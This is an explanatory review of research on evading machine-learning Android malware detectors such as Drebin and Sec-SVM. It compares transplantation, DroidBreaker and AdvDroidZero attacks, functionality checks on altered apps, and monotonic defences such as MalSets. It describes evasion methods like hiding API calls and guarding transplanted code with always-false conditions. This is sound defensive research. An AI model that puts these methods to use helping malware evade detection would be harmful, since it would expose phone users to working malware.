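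An altered app that starts normally is weak evidence that the malware still works. As Scano and colleagues point out, malicious code often runs as a background service with no visible sign on the screen, so an app can lose its malicious function and still start. Inserted code can also break an app without ever running. Android checks the bytecode of a class when it loads it, so a faulty insertion into one of the app's own classes can stop the app. When Scano and colleagues later tested apps from this attack for preserved behaviour, many did not work. The 2020 result therefore shows that Sec-SVM accepted the altered files as benign, but it is much less certain how many were still working malware.

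### Why the limit on weights helped so little

In this experiment, Sec-SVM still limited how far each changed feature could lower the score, but a single transplant can change many features at once.

In a hypothetical example, a piece of code from a benign app contains a web address and nine other features, such as API calls and the names of screens. Drebin gives the address a weight of −2.5 and ignores the other nine. Sec-SVM cannot rely so heavily on one feature, so it gives each of the ten a weight of −0.25. A malicious app with none of these features scores +2.0 under both detectors.

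| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the web address | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| Weight of each of the nine other features | 0 | −0.25 |
| Score before the attack | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Score after copying the whole piece | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features needed if the attacker adds them singly | 1 | 9 |
| Pieces of code needed | 1 | 1 |

Ten weights of −0.25 add up to the same total as one weight of −2.5. Sec-SVM would appear nine times as hard to evade in a feature-space test, even though the attacker copies the same piece of code in both cases.

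If each transplanted piece of code adds at most m benign features and no weight exceeds u in magnitude, then p pieces can lower the score by at most p × m × u. Sec-SVM keeps u small but does not limit m, which depends on how Android apps are written and how the detector extracts features.

Spreading the weight may even help this kind of attack. When training cannot put all the weight on the web address, it shifts some of it to other features that carry similar information. These are usually features that occur in the same apps as the address, as features from the same library or screen do because developers include them together. Sec-SVM could therefore divide the weight among features that one transplant adds all at once. Pierazzi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from how the classifier learns.

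Real transplants bring in more extra code than the invented one. In an example from Scano and colleagues, the attacker wanted to add a single web address, but the transplant also brought in the rest of the class that contained it, an unneeded API call, and a placeholder version of Android's telephony class. Such additions can raise the score, so the attack discards pieces whose features add up to a malicious score.

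Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original evaluation of Sec-SVM did, overestimates the detector's robustness. To support this, they compared general statistics of the altered apps with those of benign apps. The statistics were only slightly higher for apps altered to evade Sec-SVM than for those altered to evade Drebin. The vast majority of altered apps stayed within the benign range, but this is a loose test because the range covered 99.7% of benign apps. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes, so even the longest waits would hardly deter an attacker.

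The protection Sec-SVM gives thus depends on the attacker's tools. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier transplantation attack by Yang and colleagues broke most of the apps it altered and began to fail after about ten changes on average. It would probably have failed against a detector that requires more than 50 changes. Sec-SVM could therefore have looked robust when tested with that attack, then let through every finished app when tested with a more stable one. A defence against transplantation has to consider which features arrive together, for instance by training on malware altered in this way. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, later added this approach.

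### The malware that Sec-SVM missed without an attack

Before any attack, Sec-SVM detected 69.0% of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Drebin detected 89.5%, so Sec-SVM missed nearly three times as many. This happened even though Pierazzi and colleagues had chosen Sec-SVM's weight limit so that the AUC would fall by no more than 2%.

The two figures are compatible because the AUC measures how well a detector ranks apps, regardless of the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious app scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose a detector gives three benign apps scores of −3, −2 and −1, and three malicious apps +1, +2 and +3. Its AUC is 1, and a threshold of zero catches all the malware. If a second detector gives the malicious apps −0.5, +1 and +2 instead, they all still score higher than the benign apps, so the AUC is still 1, but the same threshold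 catches only two of the three.

Limits on weights could plausibly have this effect, since the score of a malicious app with only a few suspicious features may no longer reach zero, even if the app still scores higher than most benign apps.

The AUC can also hide a loss of accuracy, because it weights all false positive rates equally. If a detector found 20 percentage points less malware at every false positive rate up to 10%, but as much as before at higher rates, its AUC would fall by only 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Yet any usable detector would have to operate below 10%. The test set contained roughly 50,000 benign apps, so a 10% false positive rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms, nearly as many as there were malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing their limits according to the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

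Pierazzi and colleagues do not report each detector's false positive rate at the threshold used, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the threshold and how much from poorer ranking. They do plot the detection curves, with an enlarged view of false positive rates up to 10% that shows only detection rates from 86% upward. Sec-SVM's 69% is below that range, which suggests that its threshold corresponded to a very low false positive rate, and that a lower threshold would have caught much of the missed malware but also raised more false alarms.

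Part of the drop in performance may come from how Sec-SVM was trained rather than from the limits. Pierazzi and colleagues trained Drebin with a standard solver for linear SVMs and Sec-SVM as a neural network, which converged less well (training stopped further from the best possible weights). They attribute the lower performance partly to this and partly to the defence itself. They could have separated the two causes by training the same network without limits and comparing its detection rate with Drebin's, but they report no such result.

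On the unadjusted counts, Sec-SVM is a worse choice than Drebin unless more than about 83% of the malware has been through the low-confidence attack. If a fraction a of the malware has been through it, the rest is unaltered, and every failed transplantation is counted in the defender's favour, Drebin detects about 5,330 − 4,770a apps and Sec-SVM about 4,108 − 3,303a. The two are equal when a is about 0.83. The break-even point would probably be lower if the detectors were compared at the same false positive rate.

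Lowering Sec-SVM's threshold could reduce the number of missed apps, but it would not have stopped the attack. In the high-confidence version, the altered apps scored within the middle half of the benign apps' scores, so at least a quarter of benign apps scored as more malicious than the altered ones. A threshold low enough to catch every altered app would have falsely flagged at least that quarter, or more than 12,000 benign apps in the test set.

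## The 2026 retest with apps checked for preserved behaviour

In their 2020 paper, Pierazzi and colleagues got every altered app they completed past Sec-SVM, but they checked only that the apps installed and started. In *DroidBreaker*, a June 2026 preprint, Scano and colleagues reran the transplantation attack and compared each altered app's behaviour with the original's. They also attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM with much smaller changes. Transplantation broke more apps than the 2020 paper had suggested, and Sec-SVM was easier to evade.

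Four of the eight researchers on Scano's team (Maiorca, Giacinto, Roli and Biggio) also designed Sec-SVM, so the finding that it failed is more believable because it counts against their own work. The team's criticism of transplantation needs more scrutiny, because DroidBreaker, the team's own attack, competes with it.

### Three tests for an altered app

Scano and colleagues test an altered app in three steps, each harder to pass than the one before:

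1. The app must rebuild and install.
2. It must run on a real phone without a fatal error while a program works through its screens as a user would. The phone's log must also show no sign that inserted calls have run, since these should stay dormant.
3. It must behave like the original. The researchers run both versions for four minutes each and record their calls to Android's functions for storage, networking, communication between app components and similar tasks. If the original makes a call that the altered copy does not, the copy fails.

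The retest used a physical phone because much modern malware hides its behaviour when it detects an emulator, and some of the apps would not install on an emulator. A program explored the apps' screens in a fixed order so that two runs could be compared.

The first step of the retest is weaker than the 2020 check, in which Pierazzi and colleagues started their apps. An app that passes the first step but fails the second might therefore have failed the 2020 check too.

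Even the third step can pass an app without testing its harmful behaviour. Malware that waits for orders from a server that has since shut down will do nothing harmful in either run, so the two recordings will match. The step can also fail an app for reasons unrelated to the attack. When Scano and colleagues tested 50 of their own altered apps, four failed. Two broke even when the researchers rebuilt them without changes, and the recording software could not capture all the calls from the other two. A functional rate from this test is therefore a comparison under identical conditions, and it could be a few points too low or too high.

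The retest used two datasets. The older one has 89,335 training apps from 2014 to 2017 and 62,302 test apps from 2018. The newer one, ELSA, has 75,000 training apps from 2017 to 2019 and 6,250 test apps from 2020 to 2022. For each dataset and type of attack, Scano and colleagues randomly picked 100 malicious apps that had been correctly detected. They left out apps whose code is packed (compressed or encrypted until the app starts), because these often crash after any change, so functional rates would probably be lower across all malware. They put up to 100 altered apps from each attack through the first step and 50 through the other two.

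### The 2020 attack, run again

With the original code, Scano and colleagues could build only 4 of 100 altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues had built 89.5% and 80.4%. The difference is too large to be due to sampling chance. Scano and colleagues had asked Pierazzi and colleagues for help and tried several configurations. They traced the difference to an incompatibility between two parts of the attack software, and found that the attack depends heavily on the versions of Android's build tools. Some of the drop may therefore come from the software's age, and it doesn't show that the 2020 build rates were wrong.

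They then repaired the attack in two stages. The table shows how many altered apps passed each step, with DroidBreaker's white-box attack for comparison.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without a fatal error | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
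| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

After the first repair, the attack built every app and all of them evaded detection, but none of the ones tested ran. They failed because Android rejected faulty classes that the software had added along with the transplanted code. The usual definition of attack success doesn't require an app to run, so the success rate would have been 100% even though apps that don't run are useless to a criminal.

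The second repair fixed the crashes, but it is unclear how many of the apps then behaved like the originals. The paper's results table lists 32 of 50 (64%), while its text gives 38 (76%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide because there are so few apps. They are roughly 50% to 76% for 32 apps, 63% to 86% for 38, and 81% to 97% for DroidBreaker's 46 of 50. DroidBreaker clearly preserves behaviour better if the correct count is 32, but its advantage is less certain if the count is 38, because the intervals overlap.

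Scano and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the conditions that guard the transplanted code. These conditions do run, and they can apparently stop the app from making some of its original calls. If so, the 2020 argument that dormant code cannot change an app's behaviour was incomplete. But two runs of a networked app can also differ for other reasons, so the explanation would be stronger if Scano and colleagues had also compared two runs of each original app.

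Pierazzi and colleagues were thus right that transplantation gets past Sec-SVM, but too confident that the apps still worked. Apps released with an ensemble defence did even worse in the same test. Berger, Hajaj and Dvir had found the same problem with a different attack in an earlier, peer-reviewed study, *Evasion Is Not Enough*. Their attack lowered Drebin's detection rate by 12%, but the functionality rate of the altered apps fell by 72%. They concluded that an app that no longer works is no threat, even if it evades detection.

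There seems to be no published reply to the retest or independent replication of it. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026), co-written by Pierazzi and Cavallaro from the 2020 attack, cites the DroidBreaker preprint as an example of work on better ways to alter apps and does not dispute its findings. It still treats transplantation as safe on the grounds that transplants only add code, and it calculates each transplant's effect on the feature vector without testing the resulting apps for preserved behaviour. Herzog and colleagues also use transplantation as their realizable attack, and put removing and hiding features out of scope. Both choices are defensible for comparing detectors, but the estimate of how many transplanted apps still work continues to depend on the 50 that Scano and colleagues checked.

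### Six small changes instead of a transplant

DroidBreaker changes individual items in an app. It can add an item common in benign apps, such as a web address, or hide an existing one so that static analysis no longer finds it but the app can still use it. Before the attack begins, DroidBreaker discards changes that stop an app from rebuilding.

In the white-box test, where the attacker could change at most 50 features, DroidBreaker evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM with all 100 apps, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be about 96%. Scano and colleagues compared it with the repaired transplantation attack and the feature-space attack from the original Sec-SVM paper. Both also succeeded every time, so the attacks differ only in the average number of features they had to change.

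| Attack | Drebin | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Repaired transplantation, as estimated beforehand | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Repaired transplantation, as measured in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The first two rows are identical. Demontis and colleagues had hoped that working apps would be much harder to change than feature vectors, but they were no harder for this attacker. The feature-space attack ignores side effects and is supposed to set a lower limit that no real attack reaches.

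The last column supports the earlier explanation of why limiting weights does so little against transplantation. An attacker who changes features one at a time needs about six times as many changes to evade Sec-SVM as to evade Drebin, so the limit works as designed. When features are added in blocks, the ratio falls to 2.7, and it falls to 1.3 once all the dependencies are counted. Most of the features in a transplanted app come with the transplanted code, whichever detector is the target.

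Sec-SVM makes the attacker do six times as much work, but six changes are still few. DroidBreaker modified 8.6 app components on average and made the file 0.17% larger, while transplantation modified 913.5 components and made it nearly 24% larger.

The figure of 6.2 is well below the earlier feature-space results, which were fifteen changes in 2017 and more than twenty additions in Melis and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that DroidBreaker can hide features, which lowers the score as much as removing them. Sec-SVM's 2017 weights left it more exposed to removals than to additions, but Demontis and colleagues expected removals to break apps. Of the 50 apps tested after DroidBreaker's changes, 46 still worked. The studies also used different data and possibly different weight limits, so the gap can't all be attributed to hiding features.

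### Black-box attacks on both detectors

An attacker who does not know the detector's weights has to find useful changes by trial and error. In the black-box test, Scano and colleagues allowed 300 changes per app and 40 queries, each of which returned the detector's score. They compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, a 2023 black-box attack by He and colleagues. The figures below are attack success rates after 40 queries, and those in brackets are adjusted for apps that no longer worked.

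| Attack | Drebin, 2018 test apps | Sec-SVM, 2018 test apps | Drebin, ELSA | Sec-SVM, ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 94% (86%) | 96% (88%) | 96% (88%) | 95% (87%) |
| AdvDroidZero | 84% (48%) | 89% (51%) | 31% (18%) | 33% (19%) |

Sec-SVM has no visible advantage over Drebin in any of the four comparisons. With 100 apps each, gaps of one to five points are within chance, so the results don't show that Sec-SVM is worse either. This makes sense given the budget, because if six well-chosen changes are enough, an attacker allowed 300 can choose badly most of the time and still succeed. DroidBreaker reached its final rate against Sec-SVM within the first ten queries on both datasets.

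APIGraph was the hardest detector to evade, though it had not been hardened against evasion. It resembles Drebin but treats API calls with similar functions as one feature, to cope with changes in Android over time. On ELSA, DroidBreaker evaded it with 66% of the apps after ten queries and 85% after forty. This grouping may give an attacker fewer useful changes to make, though the advantage mostly disappeared on the older dataset.

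AdvDroidZero did poorly partly because it breaks apps. Of 100 altered apps, 66 passed the first step. In the sample of 50, 42 ran without a fatal error and 28 behaved like the originals. This 56% functional rate accounts for most of the difference between the raw and adjusted figures.

Even the adjusted figures may flatter it. If the 50 apps had been a random sample of all 100, about 33 of them should have got past the first step, and no more than that could have run. Since 42 ran, the sample probably came from the apps that had already passed. In that case the adjusted rates leave out the third that failed earlier, and AdvDroidZero's success against Sec-SVM on the older dataset would be about 34% instead of 51%. (This assumes that the raw rate did not already count those apps as failures.)

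### How a faulty attack makes a detector look robust

A low attack success rate can mean that the detector is good or that the attack is bad. When AdvDroidZero was used against Drebin on ELSA, 18% of the malware evaded detection and still worked. With DroidBreaker, the figure was 88% for the same detector and malware population. Drebin dates from 2014 and has no protection against evasion, but a test with AdvDroidZero alone would have made it look like a successful defence.

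The white-box tests of Sec-SVM are an even clearer case. Adjusted for apps that no longer worked, the success rates were:

| White-box attack on Sec-SVM | Evaded and still worked |
|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 0% (no apps built) |
| Transplantation, first repair | 0% |
| Transplantation, both repairs | 64% or 76% |
| DroidBreaker | 92% |

Someone who ran the 2020 code against a new detector would have found almost no evasive apps. A detector's designer hopes for that result and so has little incentive to look for a bug. Testing the attack on an undefended detector as well makes the problem easier to spot. Scano and colleagues' first run produced only four evasive apps against plain Drebin, which was already known to be easy to evade, and this suggested that the attack was at fault.

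Checking whether the altered apps work does not solve this problem, because it corrects the opposite error, in which broken apps count as successful attacks and the detector looks weaker than it is. An attack that breaks many apps then has a low success rate, which makes the detector look stronger again. AdvDroidZero's adjusted success rate of 19% against Sec-SVM on ELSA accurately measures that attack, but the better attack's 87% is a better measure of Sec-SVM, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works best. Averaging over several attacks would also make the detector look stronger than it is, though by less.

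Even an attack without bugs can give misleading results. McFadden and colleagues compared several attacks that all transplant pieces of benign code into malware but choose those pieces in different ways. Their own attack, REPLICANT, learns how to choose by trial and error on a stand-in detector, then uses what it learned against the target. In the comparison below, the stand-in was the same type of detector as the target but was trained on different apps. The attacker could query the target twenty times and saw only its verdict. The success rates are averages over three feature sets and ten repetitions.

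| How the attacker chose the changes | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| AdvDroidZero's method | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| EvadeDroid's method (random, keeping what helps) | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method (largest effect first) | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Sec-SVM was no harder to evade than the standard SVM when the attacker picked the most useful changes first. It was 20 percentage points harder to evade with AdvDroidZero's method, but that method did no better than random choice in this test. Limiting the weights makes a badly chosen change less likely to succeed by luck, so it protects almost only against careless attackers.

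The two studies disagree about AdvDroidZero, since Scano and colleagues found that it evaded Sec-SVM slightly more often than it evaded Drebin. But they tested it in quite different ways. Scano and colleagues ran the published tool on real apps and let it see the target's score, whereas McFadden and colleagues rebuilt its method around transplants, gave it fewer transplants to choose from than the other attacks, and made it rely on the stand-in's score. None of their figures are adjusted for broken apps. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

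Training a detector on weak attacks causes a related problem. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, call an attack a poor proxy if a detector hardened against it still fails against the attack that matters. In their experiments, detectors retrained on altered feature vectors did up to 96% worse against altered apps than detectors retrained on altered apps.

### What Sec-SVM missed without an attack

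Scano and colleagues also report recall and precision on unaltered apps at each detector's own threshold, but not false positive rates. The last column adds the number of false alarms each detector raised per 1,000 malicious apps in the test set, calculated from its recall and precision.

| Test | Detector | Recall | Precision | Missed per 1,000 malicious apps | False alarms per 1,000 malicious apps |
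|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 apps, 10,000 features | Drebin | 87.7% | 72.9% | 123 | 326 |
| | Sec-SVM | 78.7% | 73.2% | 213 | 288 |
| 2018 apps, all features | Drebin | 84.9% | 72.5% | 151 | 322 |
| | Sec-SVM | 82.7% | 72.0% | 173 | 321 |
| ELSA, all features | Drebin | 77.3% | 97.7% | 227 | 18 |
| | Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 94.0% | 246 | 48 |

The loss of nine percentage points in the 10,000-feature version is less than half the 20 points in Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment, even though these test apps were newer than the training apps. This fits their suspicion that poor training caused part of their gap. Sec-SVM also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in this version, so a lower threshold would recover a little of the missed malware.

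With all features, the loss is only about two points. A plausible reason is that a list of 10,000 leaves Sec-SVM fewer suspicious features to build up a high score from. The white-box and black-box tests may also have used different implementations, which could account for some of the difference.

On ELSA, recall alone hides most of the cost. Sec-SVM missed 19 more malicious apps per 1,000 than Drebin, which seems minor, but it also raised more than two and a half times as many false alarms. (The counts are small, because the ELSA test set has only 6,250 apps in total.)

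McFadden and colleagues' results on newer Google Play apps, dated 2021 to 2024, also suggest that Sec-SVM performs moderately worse than the standard SVM. They report F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. In the first month after training, F1 was 81.7% for the standard SVM and 78.7% for Sec-SVM. Over three years without retraining, F1 averaged 25.8% and 24.7%, so the age of the model mattered far more than the choice between the two.

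If every malicious app had gone through DroidBreaker's black-box attack, Drebin would still flag about 5% of the malware in the 2018 apps, and Sec-SVM about 3%. On ELSA, Drebin would flag about 3% and Sec-SVM about 4%. These figures combine each detector's clean recall with the attack's success rate. In the white-box test, neither detector flagged any of the altered apps.

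## Detectors restricted to features that are hard to manipulate

Sec-SVM limits how much each feature counts, but it keeps features that an attacker can easily alter, such as web addresses. A designer could instead build a detector only from features that are hard to change. But "hard to change" can mean hard to remove from an app or hard to add to one. Many Drebin features are hard to remove, but almost none are hard to add.

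### What an attacker can add and remove

Demontis and colleagues assessed how an attacker could change each kind of Drebin feature without breaking the app.

| Feature | Adding it | Removing or hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Safe, because an extra permission doesn't affect existing functions | Not possible without limiting what the app can do |
| Filtered intents | Generally safe | Not possible without limiting what the app can do |
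| Component names | Generally safe | Possible for some names, but hard to automate |
| API calls | Safe in code that never runs | Possible, but a mistake can break the app |
| Network addresses | Safe in code that never runs | Possible, for example by encrypting the address |

Malware that needs permission to send SMS messages will keep that permission in its feature vector, which makes manifest permissions look robust. But the attacker can add benign-looking features that outweigh the permission.

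The manifest is a convenient place for an attacker to add features. In the 2017 white-box attack on the standard SVM, three of the five most frequent changes were additions to the manifest, namely two permissions and a declaration that the app uses a touchscreen. Each of these features occurred in less than 1% of the malware, and the SVM had learned to treat them as signs of a benign app.

### The manifest-only Sec-SVM

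Demontis and colleagues trained a variant of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone to test whether features that an attacker cannot remove would stop malware from closely imitating benign apps. Both versions used 10,000 features, so the variant had to include less informative manifest features that the full detector left out.

| Features | Full Sec-SVM | Manifest-only Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Component names | 2,542 | 8,904 |
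| Permissions | 152 | 243 |
| Hardware components and filtered intents | 316 | 853 |
| Features from the bytecode | 6,990 | 0 |

Component names made up 89% of the variant's feature list. DroidBreaker can rename components automatically, so only the other 1,096 features fit the description of hard to remove.

Without an attack, the manifest-only variant detected clearly less malware than the full Sec-SVM. It also typically did worse on malware obfuscated with DexGuard, even though DexGuard mostly changes the bytecode and leaves the manifest nearly intact. This is probably because the variant ignored all the evidence in the code, and so missed more of this malware even before it was obfuscated.

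Demontis and colleagues attacked the variant only by adding features, because their simulated attacker never removed anything from the manifest. Its largest weight was 0.5, as in the full Sec-SVM, so the most that one added feature could lower the score was the same for both detectors. They plotted the variant's detection rate under attack but did not claim that the restriction had made it more robust.

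Their mimicry test suggests that it would not help much, since malware in that test came to resemble benign apps even though the attacker removed nothing from the manifest. All of these attacks changed only feature vectors, so there are no results for the manifest-only detector against working apps.

### Putting a price on each feature

Some features are harder to manipulate than others. SecureDroid, which Chen, Hou and Ye proposed in 2017, takes this difficulty into account when selecting features. Demontis and colleagues suggested giving larger weights in Sec-SVM to features that are harder to manipulate, but they doubted that anyone could reliably identify those features.

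*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) turns the idea into a rule that a designer can check. It divides features into those that are low-cost and those that are high-cost to manipulate. Low-cost features may decide borderline cases, but if the classifier is confident that a sample is malicious, an attacker must not be able to evade it by changing only low-cost features.

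For a linear detector with yes/no features, the rule is simple. If J is the set of low-cost features, changing them can lower the score by at most

Σ |wₖ|, summed over the features k in J

If training keeps this sum below some value δ, every app that scores above δ stays flagged, however the attacker changes the features that are easy to manipulate.

The settings screen and the web address are both easy to add to the invented app from earlier. The absolute values of their weights add up to 1.9, more than the malicious app's score of +0.9. If the designer limited that sum to 0.5, the app would still score at least +0.4 after both additions.

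A full Drebin feature list makes this much harder. Component names and network addresses made up 6,319 of the 10,000 features in the 2017 experiment. If they shared a total weight of 0.5 equally, each would get less than 0.0001, so the designer might as well drop them. That may not reduce accuracy much, since Daoudi and colleagues got similar results with a far smaller set of features.

A more serious problem is that every kind of feature in the table above is easy to add. If J includes every feature that is easy to add or remove, it includes all of them, and a strict limit leaves the detector with almost nothing to use. Declaring an Android permission is free, whereas some features in other areas of security cost money to fake. The 2021 paper gives the example of an account's number of followers, which a spammer would have to pay to increase.

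Features also become easier to manipulate as attackers' tools improve. A designer who treated API calls as hard to hide in 2017 would have to revise that estimate now, because DroidBreaker can hide them, usually without breaking the app.

It is more useful to consider adding and removing features separately. If a feature is hard to remove but easy to add, a detector can safely count it as evidence of malware but not as evidence that an app is benign.

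### Detectors whose score cannot fall

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector. The first uses only features that are hard for the attacker to modify, with any classifier. The second uses features that the attacker can only increase, with a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature is added. The manifest-only Sec-SVM met neither condition, because the attacker could add to its features and some of its weights were negative.

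A linear detector is monotonic if it has no negative weights. Suppose x′ is the vector of an altered app that has all the features of the original app x and perhaps some new ones. Then

f(x′) − f(x) = Σ wₖ (x′ₖ − xₖ)

Each difference in brackets is 0 or 1, so if no weight is negative, the sum cannot be negative. This holds however many features the attacker adds, and whether the attacker adds them one at a time or in a block. Monotonicity therefore fixes the weakness that let transplantation defeat Sec-SVM.

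The invented detector illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of this protection. The table below adds a benign messaging app that sends SMS messages, starts after a reboot, and has both of the benign features. A score of 0 or more means malware.

| App | Original weights, bias −1.0 | Negative weights set to 0, bias −1.0 | Negative weights set to 0, bias −1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious app | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
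| Malicious app with the web address added | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Malicious app with getDeviceId() hidden | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Benign messaging app | −1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Without negative weights, adding the web address no longer helps the attacker. But the detector wrongly flags the messaging app, because its settings screen and web address no longer count in its favour. Lowering the bias to −1.4 fixes the false alarm but leaves the malicious app closer to the boundary, so an attacker can evade the detector by hiding one call.

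Retraining could not fully solve this problem. The messaging app has every feature of the malware with the hidden call, plus two more. Any monotonic classifier must therefore score the messaging app at least as high as the malware, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the messaging app.

Researchers first measured this trade-off on other kinds of malware. In 2018, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained monotonic boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together) on Windows programs. The detection rate fell by about 13%, which Incer's team regarded as the trade-off for security, according to Herzog and colleagues. That figure doesn't include any change in false alarms. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the strength of the requirement, which applies to benign files as well as malicious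 ones.

Chen and colleagues tried weaker requirements for PDF files. One, for example, requires only that the detector still flag a malicious file after an attacker inserts content into a limited number of its parts. They note that protecting against more insertions can affect the false positive rate, because the altered malicious files start to resemble benign ones.

### Monotonic detectors on Android

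Herzog and colleagues compared monotonic and ordinary Android detectors on 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two VirusTotal scanners flagged it, and about 10% qualified. They trained each detector on the 2021 apps. Every month after that, they labeled the 400 new apps the detector was least certain about and updated it. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

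Most of the detectors used the same 10,000 Drebin features. The white-box attacker could transplant up to 100 pieces of benign code into each malicious app and always chose the piece that lowered the score most. The success rates in the table are averages over the 30 months, and the altered apps were not added to the training data.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Attack success, ordinary version | Attack success, monotonic version |
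|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

Herzog and colleagues trained Sec-SVM and the monotonic version of Drebin with the same method, but they kept Sec-SVM's weights between −0.5 and +0.5 and the monotonic version's between 0 and 2. Sec-SVM had an F1 of 26.9%, only 3.3 points higher than the monotonic version's, and the attack succeeded against it every time. If attackers can only add features, raising the lower limit on the weights to zero is the better choice.

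Herzog and colleagues don't give separate false positive rates in their results tables, so it is unclear how much of each loss in F1 comes from missed malware and how much from false alarms. An operator would need that breakdown to choose a threshold.

The zeros in the last column follow from the mathematics. The attack used feature changes that researchers had computed in advance for each piece of code, and Herzog and colleagues do not report building or running any altered apps. That omission would normally be serious, but it matters less here because the guarantee covers every possible addition, including any that a working app could contain. The guarantee holds only if the detector still finds all the original features in the altered app.

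Hidden features break that condition. Herzog and colleagues call removing malicious features from working apps an open problem. Scano and colleagues did not test DroidBreaker on a monotonic detector, and no published study seems to have tested a monotonic Android detector against working apps with hidden features.

The monotonic version of Drebin might do badly on such a test. It allows weights of up to 2, so hiding one feature could lower its score by up to four times as much as in Herzog and colleagues' Sec-SVM. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, so an attacker would not necessarily need only a quarter as many changes. A designer could also lower the upper limit, or give positive weights only to features that are hard to remove, such as permissions. The second option would combine the monotonic rule with the manifest-only approach, and probably their losses in detection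 too.

### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier if its features are first processed in the right way. Monotonicity therefore need not reduce accuracy more than robustness itself does. The loss in accuracy depends on the features that the monotonic classifier receives. They propose ERDALT, a framework that learns the feature processing and the classifier together.

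MalSets also learns how to process the features, in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text model turns every string that Drebin extracts into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any string in the app produced.
4. It multiplies these 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up, along with a bias.

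Adding a string can never lower a maximum, so the score cannot fall. The neural network in the second step can have negative weights because it processes each string separately, so a new string does not change the numbers for the old ones. DeepDrebin lacks this protection because its first layer adds up the contributions of all features. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only its last layer to non-negative weights, F1 fell to 17.5% and the attack still succeeded every time.

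Taking the maximum also prevents many slightly suspicious features from adding up. If a detector adds weights, 100 features of weight 0.02 raise a large benign app's score as much as one feature of weight 2 raises a malicious app's. But replacing the maximum with a sum in MalSets lowered F1 by only about two points, so this effect explains little of its advantage over the monotonic version of DeepDrebin. Most of the advantage comes from processing each feature separately. A version that took maxima but used the same fixed list of 10,000 features as DeepDrebin already reached 36.9%.

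A detector with a fixed list of strings ignores any that first appear after training, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. Reading every string avoids this limitation. A longer list also makes it less likely that a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one. If one does, a monotonic detector must score the benign app at least as high as the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings.

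On unaltered apps, MalSets still scores almost ten F1 points lower than its ordinary version, and two of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison also did better than it. The better of the two, DRMD, reached an F1 of 43.6%, but this fell to zero under the white-box attack.

A detector that is sometimes evaded can still be more useful than one that never is. In another test, Herzog and colleagues included the attacked apps in each month's pool for labelling and retraining. DRMD kept an F1 of 32% to 34%, even though between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks succeeded. The monotonic version of Drebin stayed at 23.6%, although no attack on it succeeded. MalSets had the highest F1 of the three, at 38.4%.

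### Ignoring code that the app cannot reach

To limit additions in another way, Demontis and colleagues suggested using the call graph, a map of which methods in a program can call which others. The detector would start at the points where Android enters the app, follow the calls, and collect features only from the methods it reaches. If an attacker added a web address in a method that nothing calls, the address would not become a feature.

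Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack gets around such a filter. It guards the copied code with a condition that is always false, but static analysis cannot easily detect this. The call graph therefore includes a path to the copied code, and the filter keeps that code's features.

A stronger filter would have to prove that the condition is always false, which no program can do in every case. According to Scano and colleagues, no machine-learning malware detector had even a simple filter by 2026. They point out that callbacks and reflection also make filtering difficult. A callback is a method that Android calls, for example when the user taps a button, and reflection lets an app choose which method to call while it is running. Both can make code that does run look unreachable.

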